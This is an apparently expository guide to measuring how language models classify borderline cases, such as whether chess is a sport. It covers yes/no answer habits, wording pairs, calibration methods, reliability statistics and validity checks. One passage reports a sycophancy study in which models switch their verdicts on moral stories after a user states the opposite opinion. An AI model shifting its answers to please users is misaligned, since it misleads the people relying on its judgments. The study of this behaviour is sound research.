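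In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain question 31 to 203 per cent more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral one. Braun also reported that four of the five answered "no" more often to the "disagree" question. He concluded that models lean towards the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The conclusion about "disagree" depends on a questionable comparison. Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the second option, "void". But someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so the "no" answers should be compared with choices of the first option. The wording-pair calculation can be done from his counts instead. Gemma 2 27B answered "yes" to 2,557 of the 3,394 English "agree" questions (75 per cent) and "no" to 1,605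 of the "disagree" questions (47 per cent). Half the difference is 14 points in favour of "yes". The same calculation gives 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 10 for Mistral-Small-24B, 15 for Llama-3.3-70B and −1 for GPT-4o.

On this reading, four of the five models leaned towards "yes" and none leaned clearly towards "no". They rejected the first option more often than they did with the neutral question, both when Braun asked if they agreed and when he asked if they disagreed. The neutral question always listed this option first, which could explain part of the difference. He tested only one prompt for each version, so other wordings might give a different result.

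Later studies don't support a general lean towards "no" either. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* used questions with known answers, such as whether someone who will probably come to a party might come. It measured bias as a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" minus its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "no". Of 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", with values from −0.66 to 0.84. The direction changed even within the Qwen3 family, where the biases from the smallest model to the largest were 0.84, 0.53, −0.57, 0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. Huang and colleagues did find a consistent lean towards "no" on moral questions. It averaged 0.11 as a half-difference, but its size depended on the combination of model and language.

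The habit can also vary from item to item. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer the question. Offering "I don't know" as an option generally reduced this tendency. A model that knows little about sepak takraw, a Southeast Asian game like volleyball played with the feet, might answer "no" to both questions of a pair, even if it shows little of this habit for football. The researcher should calculate the habit separately for each activity instead of subtracting one average from the whole list.

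### When the two questions are not opposites

The calculation assumes that each activity falls under exactly one of "sport" and its opposite term. The pair "Is darts a sport?" and "Is darts a game?" badly violates this assumption, because darts can be both. Even a better pair can violate it if the model classifies some borderline activities as neither clearly a sport nor clearly a non-sport.

Suppose a model has no answering habit. It calls an activity a sport if its fit is above 6 and a non-sport if its fit is below 4. Chess has a fit of 5. The log-odds of yes are then 5 − 6 = −1 for "sport" and 4 − 5 = −1 for "non-sport", so the model mostly answers "no" to both. Half the difference is 0 and half the sum is −1. The researcher would reasonably conclude that chess lies on the boundary, but would wrongly conclude that the model has a habit of saying "no".

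In general, the calculation puts the boundary midway between the two thresholds and subtracts half the gap between them from the habit. If some activities fall under both terms, the model appears to have a habit of saying "yes". Clear cases don't reveal the mistake. For football, with a fit of 10, the log-odds are 4 and −6, and half their sum is again −1.

Huang faces this problem with "approve" and "oppose", since it is possible to do neither. He acknowledges that forced answers cannot fully distinguish neutrality from inconsistency, but gives some reasons to think neutrality does not explain his results. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but Sonnet had a strong bias towards the word "no" and GPT-5.4-mini had almost none. This is good evidence that being undecided doesn't by itself make a model answer "no" to both questions,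 though the two models may still understand "oppose" differently.

The sports researcher can offer "borderline" as a third answer in a pilot. If the model chooses it for the activities that otherwise get two noes, the likely explanation is a gap between the terms. She can also replace "sport" and "pastime" with a pair that leaves less room for a gap, such as "true" and "false", although a model may still hold that it is neither true nor false that chess is a sport.

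The probability benchmark gives some evidence about which opposites models handle best. Changing "Is it true that…?" to "Is it false that…?" reduced average accuracy from 71 to 58 per cent, the smallest fall among five such pairs. Changing "Does it follow that…?" to "Does it not follow that…?" reduced it from 68 to 29 per cent. In another comparison, models did better with "incorrect" and "invalid" (52 per cent) than with "not correct" and "not valid" (34 per cent). These logic problems are harder than asking whether darts is a sport, but the results are another reason to avoid the word "not". Even the best pair is imperfect, so it makes sense to use two or three pairs and check whether the results agree.

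### Word, position, letter and verdict

When a model answers "yes" to "Do you approve? Answer only with yes or no", it gives an affirmative verdict, uses the word "yes" and picks the option listed first. A preference for any of these could have produced the answer. A wording pair cancels all three preferences if they are equally strong in both questions, which is enough for estimating the judgment. But it doesn't show which preference the model has, so the researcher can't predict how a different answer format would change the answers.

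Huang built a set of questions to separate these preferences and tried it on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations that differed mostly in their reasoning settings. He used 20 moral dilemmas, each with a choice between breaking a moral rule for the greater good and following it. The models answered in 1,353,104 fresh conversations. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer questions about the other two.

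The first part of the design reverses both the question (approve or oppose) and the order of the answers ("yes or no" or "no or yes"). This gives one estimate of the habit for each order. Half the sum of the two estimates is the model's tendency to choose a particular word, which stays the same when the order changes. Half the difference is its tendency to choose a particular position, which changes sign.

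In the second part, letters replace the words, as in "A for yes or B for no". Huang again varies the question and the order, and also swaps the letters' meanings, making eight versions. Each letter means "yes" in four of them, and "yes" comes first in four. A model that always chose A, or always chose the first option, would therefore give the affirmative verdict exactly half the time. So would a model that followed only its judgment, because it would affirm that it approves and deny that it opposes, or the reverse. A model that affirms more than half the time has a preference for the affirmative verdict itself, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*.

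The percentages below follow from the pulls he reports for three models with reasoning off. They show how often each model gave the affirmative answer, averaged over the "approve" and "oppose" wordings. A model with no answering habit would score 50%.

| Model | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 26 | 52 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 47 | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 51 | 71 |

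Sonnet 4.5 rarely answered "yes", whether it was asked if it approved of a course of action or if it opposed one. Most of this came from a bias towards the word "no" (−0.70 on Huang's scale). The rest came from a bias towards the second option (−0.21), which is why the share of "yes" answers rose from 5 to 26 per cent when "yes" came second. When the model answered with letters instead, it affirmed about half the time, so it was not biased towards negative verdicts themselves. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less certain than the others, because only 43 per cent of its planned sets of four yes-or-no questions produced four readable answers, and its letter results cover only 11 dilemmas.

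GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite profile. Its yes-or-no answers were almost balanced, but when it answered with letters it affirmed 71 per cent of the time, which is a verdict attachment of 0.42. It showed the same kind of preference with numbers and other symbols. Luna would have appeared to be among the least biased models if the check had used only "yes" and "no".

In a yes-or-no question, "yes" is always the affirmative verdict, so a measured preference for the word "yes" includes any preference for affirming. Luna's near-zero result could mean that a preference for affirming cancels a preference for the word "no", or that Luna prefers affirming only when the answers are letters. The yes-or-no data alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

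Luna's preference also depended on how Huang reversed the question. In a follow-up, he rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 with the three sets of labels, which could be chance. Its yes-or-no answers showed a pull towards "no" of −0.29, where before there had been almost none. The pull towards "no" became stronger for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. An answering habit therefore depends partly on the particular pair of wordings, so a researcher who replaces "Is it false that darts is a sport?" with "Is darts merely a pastime?" has to measure the habit again.

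### Clear cases hide a habit

A habit changes the share of "yes" answers most for activities near the boundary. In the darts example, a habit of −0.63 lowered that share by 15 points. Suppose the model has the same habit for football, but its judgment is 4 in log-odds. It then calls football a sport 96.7 per cent of the time under the first wording and 99.0 per cent under the second. Half the difference is about 1 point, so a list made up mostly of activities like football would make the model look almost free of habits.

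Huang uses a similar formula to separate the model's habit from the choice of dilemmas:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here p is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking course, and θ is how strongly the model favours it. The ± stands for the two members of a pair, because a habit of size m favours this course in one and opposes it in the other. The term s sets how gradually the answers change as θ rises, so a model with a small s switches abruptly from one answer to the other.

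Huang estimated θ without a yes-or-no question by having the models rate how acceptable each course of action was. He varied the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant "acceptable", giving 24 versions for each dilemma, and subtracted one course's average rating from the other's. The ratings also varied with the wording, but only by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with yes-or-no effects as large as 0.91.

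Three configurations had almost no bias on average, for different reasons. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a large habit would have been visible in its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three. According to the fitted formula, it tended to answer "no" and to favor the first option, and these tendencies partly offset each other. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly that Huang could not estimate its habit well.

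A researcher who wants to correct a model's answers about chess needs a wording pair about chess, because the habit measured on other activities may not predict its size there. Huang tried this kind of prediction for Haiku 4.5, fixing his forecasts for ten new dilemmas before he looked at the yes-or-no answers. The average pull towards "no" was close to the forecast (−0.49 against −0.44), and so was the average position effect, partly because errors cancelled. The forecasts for individual dilemmas were poor, with a correlation of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position.

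### Reasoning and free text

Reasoning before answering reduces some biases but not others. When Huang turned reasoning on, the overall yes-or-no bias shrank by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly eliminated the preference for a position but left the preference for a word. GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 at low effort, then fell to 0.11 at high effort. Luna's overall bias didn't change, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22. Song and colleagues found that writing out a chain of reasoning tended to increase the bias towards "no".

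Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 per cent of calls, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1 per cent. A researcher who compares "reasoning on" with "reasoning off" should check how much text the model produced before it answered.

Free text avoids the answer words and letters. Huang had the models say in their own words what they would do, and two other models classified each reply as choosing one course, choosing the other or making no clear choice. Both classified 97.5 per cent of the 23,035 replies as making a clear choice, and their classifications differed only on whether a reply made a clear choice, never on which course it chose. The free-text results correlated at 0.87 with the ratings in the median configuration, and equally well with the judgments from the yes-or-no pairs.

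This agreement is the best evidence that wording pairs capture something real about a model's judgment, since the habits in the three methods should differ. The high rate of clear choices, which Huang uses to argue that the models were not neutral, is less informative because at least one of his free-text prompts opened with "You must decide", which leaves little room for neutrality. The judges may also agree partly because they make the same errors. When Huang read 120 difficult replies himself, his reading nearly always matched theirs if both found a choice, but he and the judges disagreed more often about whether there was one.

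### From moral verdicts to sports

The crossed design needs little change for category membership, because a model can prefer "yes", the letter A or the first position whatever the question is about. Four yes-or-no versions and eight lettered versions of the question about darts would be enough to separate these preferences. Evidence from outside moral dilemmas also suggests that answer words matter. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how ending a question with "right?" changed the share of affirmative answers, first with "yes" and "no" and then with letters whose meanings it swapped. Switching to letters cut the increase from 32 percentage points to 4 for MythoMax and from 16 to 0 for Qwen-2.5-72B. In most models where "right?" reduced agreement, it still did so with letters.

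The sizes of the habits don't generalize from one set of questions to another. Luna's verdict attachment changed when Huang rewrote the same dilemmas, so the researcher has no reason to expect 0.42 for questions about sport. She also can't infer that a model with a strong "no" habit on moral questions will have one on her questions.

In a dilemma, refusing one course usually means taking the other, so the model has to choose, but chess need not be clearly a sport or clearly not one. Double noes, where the model rejects both a description and its opposite, are therefore more likely to reflect a real gap between the two in the sports study. For the same reason, the free-text question shouldn't require the model to pick a side. She could ask, "In your own words, would you count chess as a sport?" and record replies that call it borderline.

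For ratings, "How clearly does darts count as a sport, from 0 to 10?" is a better question than "How good an example of a sport is darts?", which would measure typicality. Like Huang, she should also ask the opposite question ("How clearly does darts fall outside sport?") and reverse the scale in half of the questions.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Researchers have also tried to correct for bias statistically, without asking an opposite question. Signal detection theory does this when the correct answers are known. Let H be the share of members that get a "yes", F the share of non-members that get a "yes", and z(p) the point on a standard normal curve below which a share p of the area lies. Then

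sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Suppose a model accepts 84 per cent of clear sports and 16 per cent of clear non-sports. Since z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1, d′ is 2 and c is 0. A second model accepts 50 per cent of the sports and 2.3 per cent of the non-sports, which gives z-values of 0 and −2. Its d′ is also 2, but its c is 1. The second model distinguishes sports from non-sports as well as the first but answers "yes" less readily.

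The theory assumes that a change in willingness to say "yes" moves the criterion, c, but does not change sensitivity, d′. Laubrock tested this by having models judge whether texts were written by AI and changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20 to 80 per cent. The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer whatever the stated share. Sensitivity changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. The assumption held better in the 14 comparisons in which neither condition produced nearly uniform answers, where the criterion moved reliably every time and sensitivity changed reliably only three times.

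Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt. Telling the model that about half of the activities are sports could by itself shift the answers, so the researcher should leave out such remarks.

The criterion still combines a model's threshold for calling an action wise with any habit of saying "no". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separates them by reversing the question. Five models, including three versions of Gemma, answered "yes" to only 19 to 36 per cent of questions about whether an action was wise, but to 75 to 90 per cent when asked whether it was unwise or a mistake. Their caution therefore came from their judgment of the actions rather than a habit of saying "no". The paper uses the reversed questions as a check, but because they gave noisier answers, it bases its main results on the original wording.

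The main limitation for the sports study is that calculating d′ and c requires an answer key, which the researcher lacks for disputed activities such as chess.

### Calibration and balanced labels

Other methods estimate the habit from the token probabilities and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared three of them:

- *Contextual calibration* asks the question with the content removed, for example by putting "N/A" in its place, and treats any preference for "yes" or "no" as bias.
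- *Batch calibration* averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of questions and subtracts the average from every individual answer.
- RBCorr, their own method, does the same but takes the average from a separate set of questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half "no".

Contextual calibration is a poor fit for category questions. If the model answers "no" to "Is N/A a sport?", it is probably right, since N/A isn't an activity. Subtracting this "no" would make the model answer "yes" too often for everything else.

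RBCorr worked well on questions with known answers. Bhatt and Ivanova tested it on 12 open-weight models, usually with 100 questions to estimate the correction. The largest gain for Llama-3.1-8B was on a reading test, where accuracy rose from 59 to 88 per cent. Batch calibration raised it almost as much, and contextual calibration raised it by 12 points. On questions about properties, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, RBCorr raised the same model's accuracy from 79 to 87 per cent. The version trained to follow instructions started at 86 per cent and gained nothing from RBCorr on those questions, so the large gains may not apply to the assistants most people use.

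Corrections estimated in one setting rarely worked in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 per cent of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22 per cent of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10 per cent of transfers between models or between prompt formats. A correction estimated for one model, or from a prompt without examples, would probably not suit another model or prompt format.

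Batch calibration and RBCorr have a more serious problem when the aim is to measure the model's own concept. Both treat a surplus of "no" as bias, but a model with a narrow concept of sport should answer "no" to most activities. Neither method can distinguish a narrow concept from a habit of answering "no". In an invented example, human labellers call 50 of 100 activities sports. The model has no answering habit, and its concept of sport includes only ten of the activities, all strenuous contests.

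| Activities | Human label | Log-odds of yes | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strenuous contests | sport | 3 | 5.1 |
| 40 gentler contests | sport | −1 | 1.1 |
| 50 pastimes | not a sport | −4 | −1.9 |

The average log-odds are (10 × 3 − 40 × 1 − 50 × 4)/100 = −2.1. Subtracting this average adds 2.1 to every activity's log-odds, which raises the 40 gentler contests above zero, so the model appears to accept 50 activities instead of 10. RBCorr would give the same result as batch calibration if its calibration questions had the same mix, because the human labels are evenly balanced.

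Here the correction has replaced the model's concept with the labellers', although it succeeds completely by the usual measures. Agreement with the human labels rises from 60 to 100 per cent, and the share of "yes" answers matches the share of sports exactly. This would be an improvement if the labels were the right answers and the model had merely been reluctant to say "yes".

Asking the question in both its positive and negative wordings would not have changed the measured concept. If the model has no habit of favoring yes or no, the log-odds for the gentler contests are −1 when the question is whether they are sports and 1 when it is whether they are not. Half the sum of the two, which estimates the habit, is zero, so there is nothing to subtract.

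## Testing whether the answers are reliable

Wording pairs give the researcher a judgment for each activity, but she might get a different one if she ran the study again. *Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement stays the same when repeated or when irrelevant details change. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two terms from psychological testing: *test-retest reliability*, for repeated runs of the same prompt, and *parallel-forms reliability*, for versions of a prompt that differ only in details that seem irrelevant. For the sports study, it helps to separate four comparisons.

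| Comparison | Example | Why the answers may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | "Is darts a sport?" ten times in a row | chance in the choice of tokens |
| Paraphrases | "Is darts a sport?" and "Does darts count as a sport?" | sensitivity to wording |
| Sessions | the same question in June and in August | changes in how the provider runs the model |
| Model versions | the same question to an old model and its successor | a different model, perhaps with a different concept |

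A model's answers can be consistent on one test and inconsistent on another. For example, it might accept darts in all ten trials with one wording and reject it in all ten with a paraphrase. If a new version of the model disagrees with the old one, the cause may be a real difference in where they draw the line rather than measurement error. Researchers should therefore report each version's results separately instead of averaging them.

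### Identical answers at temperature zero

Suppose the probability of "yes" for chess is 0.51. A hundred runs at temperature zero would then all give "yes", and the researcher would learn no more from them than from the first run alone. If a trivial change of wording lowered the probability to 0.49, all hundred runs would give "no".

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that even this repeatability holds only in theory. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on what else the chip is processing, and providers usually process many customers' prompts together.

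Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities change when four open-weight models run the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. This is partly because a change of 0.1 in log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 by about 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1. Each model ran on a single chip, which the researchers consider the best case, so hosted models that run on several chips may vary more.

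*M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, reports that a model's answers still vary at temperature zero, but only on the few items where two answers are nearly tied. An activity whose answer changes at this setting is therefore probably close to the boundary, though one whose answer never changes may be close too. Reasoning models vary more, because a small early difference can grow over a long chain of reasoning. Some models don't let users set the temperature, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

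Repeats at a temperature above zero are more informative, but ten identical answers can still come from a fairly unsettled judgment. A model that rejects darts 26 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of accepting it ten times in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* allows for a 13 per cent chance of the opposite answer after 21 identical ones.

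### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is *percentage agreement*, the share of activities that get the same verdict both times. For wording pairs, the researcher has to compare the verdicts, not the answer words.

Two sets of answers can agree often just because nearly all of them are noes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected if the two sets kept their yes-rates but were otherwise unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, the researcher asks about 100 activities under two wordings, once with a balanced list and once with a list of mostly non-sports.

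| | Balanced list | Mostly non-sports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted under each wording | 50 | 10 |
| Accepted under both | 45 | 5 |
| Rejected under both | 45 | 85 |
| Observed agreement (A) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement (E) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Both lists give 90 per cent agreement. The lower kappa for the second list is justified, because the two wordings accept ten activities each but have only five in common. However, kappa depends on the yes-rates, so values from different lists are hard to compare, and it is undefined when every answer is the same. It therefore makes sense to report the agreement, the yes-rates and kappa together.

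### The generalizability coefficient

The researcher can use the *generalizability coefficient* to work out whether she needs more repeats or more wordings, which she can't do with the other two measures. The coefficient is the share of the variance in the activities' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the activities, rather than from wording or chance.

Suppose she scores each verdict as 1 (sport) or 0 (not a sport), and a pilot gives these invented variances:

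- Between items, 0.10: some activities get more yeses than others, whatever the wording.
- Item by wording, 0.03: a wording favours some activities more than others.
- Residual, 0.05: the same question about the same activity gets different answers by chance.

With w wordings and r repeats of each, the coefficient is

G = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03/w + 0.05/(w × r))

Ten repeats of one wording give a coefficient of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.03 + 0.005) ≈ 0.74. Two repeats of each of five wordings also take ten calls per activity, but give 0.10/(0.10 + 0.006 + 0.005) ≈ 0.90. Even unlimited repeats of one wording would raise the coefficient only to 0.77, because repeats don't reduce the 0.03. Ten wordings asked once each would do slightly better than five asked twice (0.93), but then the researcher could not tell the effect of a wording from chance.

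Repeats are more useful when more of the variation in answers comes from chance. In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, chance accounted for only 9.8 per cent of the variation between differently worded rating questions in the median configuration, and the wording accounted for the other 90.2 per cent. Four in ten repeated questions got the same answer every time, even at temperature 1. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), however, found that averaging repeated runs substantially raised test-retest reliability for every model it analysed, as we should expect from a measure that counts only the variation between repeats.

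*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find the sources of variance before spending the rest of the budget. It also warns that the pilot's result depends on which prompts are included. Five near-identical paraphrases would make the sports questions look less sensitive to wording than they are.

The same reasoning applies to other parts of the study. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which audits the brands that models recommend, uses a version of the formula to decide between more repeats and more models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examines benchmarks that a judge model scores. If a judge's scores are biased towards one of the models, only adding judges reduces the bias, however many test items there are. The same limit applies when a sports researcher uses one model to read another's free-text answers.

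The formula above leaves out the error from a wording that raises the yes-rate of every activity equally. Such a wording doesn't change the activities' order, so it doesn't affect G, which is a *relative* coefficient, but it can push chess over the boundary. *Absolute* coefficients, such as the one that *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines alongside a relative one, include such shifts in the error. If the variance between wordings were 0.02, the absolute coefficient would be 0.10/0.155 ≈ 0.65 for ten repeats of one wording and 0.10/0.115 ≈ 0.87 for two repeats of five. A researcher who wants to know which activities the model counts as sports, and not just how it ranks them, needs the absolute coefficient.

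### Clear items can hide an unstable boundary

A shortage of borderline items inflates kappa as well as percentage agreement. If the ten activities whose answers changed in the balanced list above were the only borderline ones, kappa would be 0.80 even though the two wordings disagreed about every borderline activity.

Clear cases such as football and watching television also raise the generalizability coefficient, because they increase the variance between items. If the researcher kept only borderline activities, that variance might fall from 0.10 to 0.02. With the other two variances unchanged, asking each of five wordings twice would then give a coefficient of 0.02/0.031 ≈ 0.65 instead of 0.90. The actual coefficient would probably be even lower, since wording and chance usually affect answers more near the concept's boundary.

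*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* measured how often models changed their verdicts on 240 moral stories after a user stated the opposite opinion. It first collected 21 answers to each story from each model to locate that model's boundary. Across ten models, a fairly confident opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on stories near the boundary than on stories where all 21 answers had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect averaged 25.5 points over all the stories and 91.7 points on the ten stories near its boundary.

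A user's disagreement probably changes a model's answers more than a paraphrase does, so the sports researcher can expect smaller effects than these. The results are another reason to report borderline activities separately. They also show that repeated sampling can miss this sensitivity, because the user's opinion shifted Sonnet 5's verdicts by 17.5 points even on stories where all 21 answers had agreed.

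### How consistent current models are

Recent studies mostly find that models' overall scores are more stable than their answers to individual questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) paraphrased factual questions and mathematical problems for 13 models. Accuracy usually changed only modestly, but many individual answers switched between correct and incorrect, with mismatch rates above 23 per cent in the worst case. Switches in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. Likewise, a model could accept twelve of the twenty activities under each of two wordings, but not the same twelve.

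A model's overall success rate can stay steady across repeated runs while its results on individual items change. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. The success rate was always close to 96 per cent, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements.

Some reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way answers are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They compared conventional scoring rules, which use the probabilities of the answer options or require the answer in a fixed form, with a judge model that checked whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's accuracy across templates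 was 0.28 with the conventional rule and 0.005 with the judge. Rankings of four open-weight models were also more consistent across templates with the judge, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematical problems, where the conventional rule recognised equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's.

This is good evidence that a poor readout can make a stable model look erratic, so the sports researcher should read a sample of full replies before concluding that the model is erratic. It is weaker evidence that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73 per cent of the questions, correctness was the same under all 12 templates. They regard this as high, but at least one template changed the result for the other 27 per cent, which is a lot for anyone who wants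 to know whether chess in particular falls inside a concept.

Requiring 12 identical results is strict, since one different answer is enough to fail. Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa but for more than two sets of answers, was 0.81. The human check covered only two models, both now old, and questions with known answers. Still, its results fit those of *Same Question, Different Answers* quite well, and the two papers differ mainly on whether the total or the individual item matters.

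Huang's data include a rare test of whether answers repeat over weeks. When he sent identical prompts to each model again, 97.5 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched after four weeks, and 98.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's matched after two. Only 85.6 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers matched. Luna probably did not change in between, because its average judgment hardly moved and its answers matched no more often after about 3 days than after 14. Its answers seem to involve more chance, so a researcher learns less from a single call to Luna than from one to either Claude model.

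### Counting items instead of calls

Suppose the researcher asks about each of the twenty activities 100 times, and the model always accepts the same twelve. After the first answer about each activity, the other 99 add no new information, so for a claim about activities in general she has twenty observations. The standard error of the 60 per cent yes-rate is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 percentage points. If she treated all 2,000 answers as independent, she would get √(0.6 × 0.4/2,000), or about 1.1 points, and her 95 per cent interval of roughly 58 to 62 per cent would be too narrow.

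She can get an interval by resampling the items, a method known as the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw twenty activities at random from the list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the answers about each activity drawn, under every wording, and calculate the yes-rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5 per cent. The interval is the range that remains.

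In this example the interval runs from about 40 to 80 per cent. She could narrow it by adding activities, but not by making more calls about the same ones. The same steps give an interval for kappa, the size of a habit or the difference between two models. If several items are versions of one activity, such as the eight ways of carrying stones across a courtyard, she should draw or leave out all eight together.

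For the same reason, Huang's intervals are based on at most 18 dilemmas, although he made 1.35 million calls. When he simulated the method with so few items, his nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time on average, so intervals from a list of twenty activities are probably somewhat too narrow as well.

Resampling also assumes that the activities resemble a random sample from some larger set. Results from a list filled with borderline cases generalize only to similar lists. For a claim about chess alone, there is only one activity, so the uncertainty comes from the wordings and the repeats.

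### Changes under an unchanged model name

A provider can change how a model behaves without changing the model's name. In a supplement to his paper, Huang compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026, using the same software and matched questions in 768 trials. With reasoning effort set to low, the model reasoned before answering in 59 per cent of the June runs and in none of the August runs. With reasoning off, a measure of its preference for a position roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while its yes-or-no bias stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care.

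According to Anthropic's documentation, this model name refers to a snapshot with fixed weights, but the software around the model, including the safety filters and the logic that selects tokens, can change and cause "minor differences". Huang could not tell which part had changed. The clearest result is that the reasoning disappeared. The position estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found a similar fall. Huang would have missed the change if he had tracked only the yes-or-no bias.

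Such changes can be mistaken for the effect of something else. Huang also compared direct requests with requests sent through a developer's command-line program, which adds its own text. By default, Anthropic's program added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools. For Sonnet 4.6, the measure of position preference differed by 0.057 between the two routes, but the comparison between June and August suggested that most of this difference was due to time rather than the program. The rest could have been chance.

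Huang recommends repeating some questions before combining answers from different dates. The sports researcher could include the same ten activities in every session, several of them borderline, to check whether the model's answers have changed. She should also mix the wordings within each session. If she asked all the "Is it true…?" questions in June and all the "Is it false…?" questions in August, she could mistake a change in the model for an answering habit. Huang acknowledges a similar weakness in his main data, which he collected one question form at a time.

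### What to do with an unstable item

Suppose the researcher gets mixed answers about three activities. She then asks about each activity 20 more times with each of five wordings. The results below are invented.

| Activity | Verdict "sport" under each wording (%) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0, 5, 0, 0, 5 | chance in the first answers |
| Snooker | 40, 55, 50, 60, 45 | close to the boundary under every wording |
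| Chess | 0, 100, 5, 95, 0 | wording |

With 20 answers and a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is about 11 points, so chance could easily produce the differences for snooker but not those for chess. For chess, the researcher should check whether an answering habit explains the pattern and whether the five questions have the same meaning. For example, "Is chess a sport?" and "Do chess players take part in sport?" might differ in meaning.

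A disputed boundary can cause either of the last two patterns. To test for this, she can give the model two definitions of "sport", one that includes contests of mental skill and one that excludes them. If the model consistently accepts chess under the first and rejects it under the second, however the question is worded, its answers were probably unstable because the word "sport" alone leaves open whether such contests count. If the answers still vary with the wording, the ambiguity of "sport" was not the main problem.

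Whatever the explanation, she should report snooker and chess as uncertain and give the figures for each wording, instead of assigning them to one side by majority. She should decide in advance how mixed the verdicts must be for an item to count as uncertain. She should keep uncertain items in the study, even though dropping them would improve every reliability figure.

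## Checking the answers against other evidence of the same concept

Suppose that in every session, and however the question is worded, the model answers that chess is not a sport, but it includes chess when the researcher asks for a list of sports for a school. Her measurement is reliable, but it doesn't predict how the model uses the word "sport" in another task. *Validity* is how well a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure, and repeating the same kind of question can't establish it.

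The conflict has several possible explanations. The model's training data may have included many arguments about whether chess is a sport, and the model may be repeating their usual conclusion. It may use a looser concept for making lists than for answering direct questions. Or the mention of a school may have led it to include any activity that schools run as a club, in which case the two tasks were about different concepts. To find out which explanation is right, the researcher needs other evidence, and it makes sense to start with the easiest to collect.

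### Predicting new answers

The researcher writes down her best description of the model's concept, such as "a contest decided by physical skill". She uses it to predict the model's answers about new activities before asking the model about them.

In an invented example, a researcher tests her description of the model's concept on 60 new activities. The model answers "no" to 42 of them, so someone who always predicted "no" would be right 70 per cent of the time. Her description predicts 54 of the 60 answers, or 90 per cent. If 5 per cent of the model's answers differ by chance from its usual answer, no description can predict more than about 95 per cent. Her description therefore gains 20 of the 25 percentage points between always predicting "no" and that limit.

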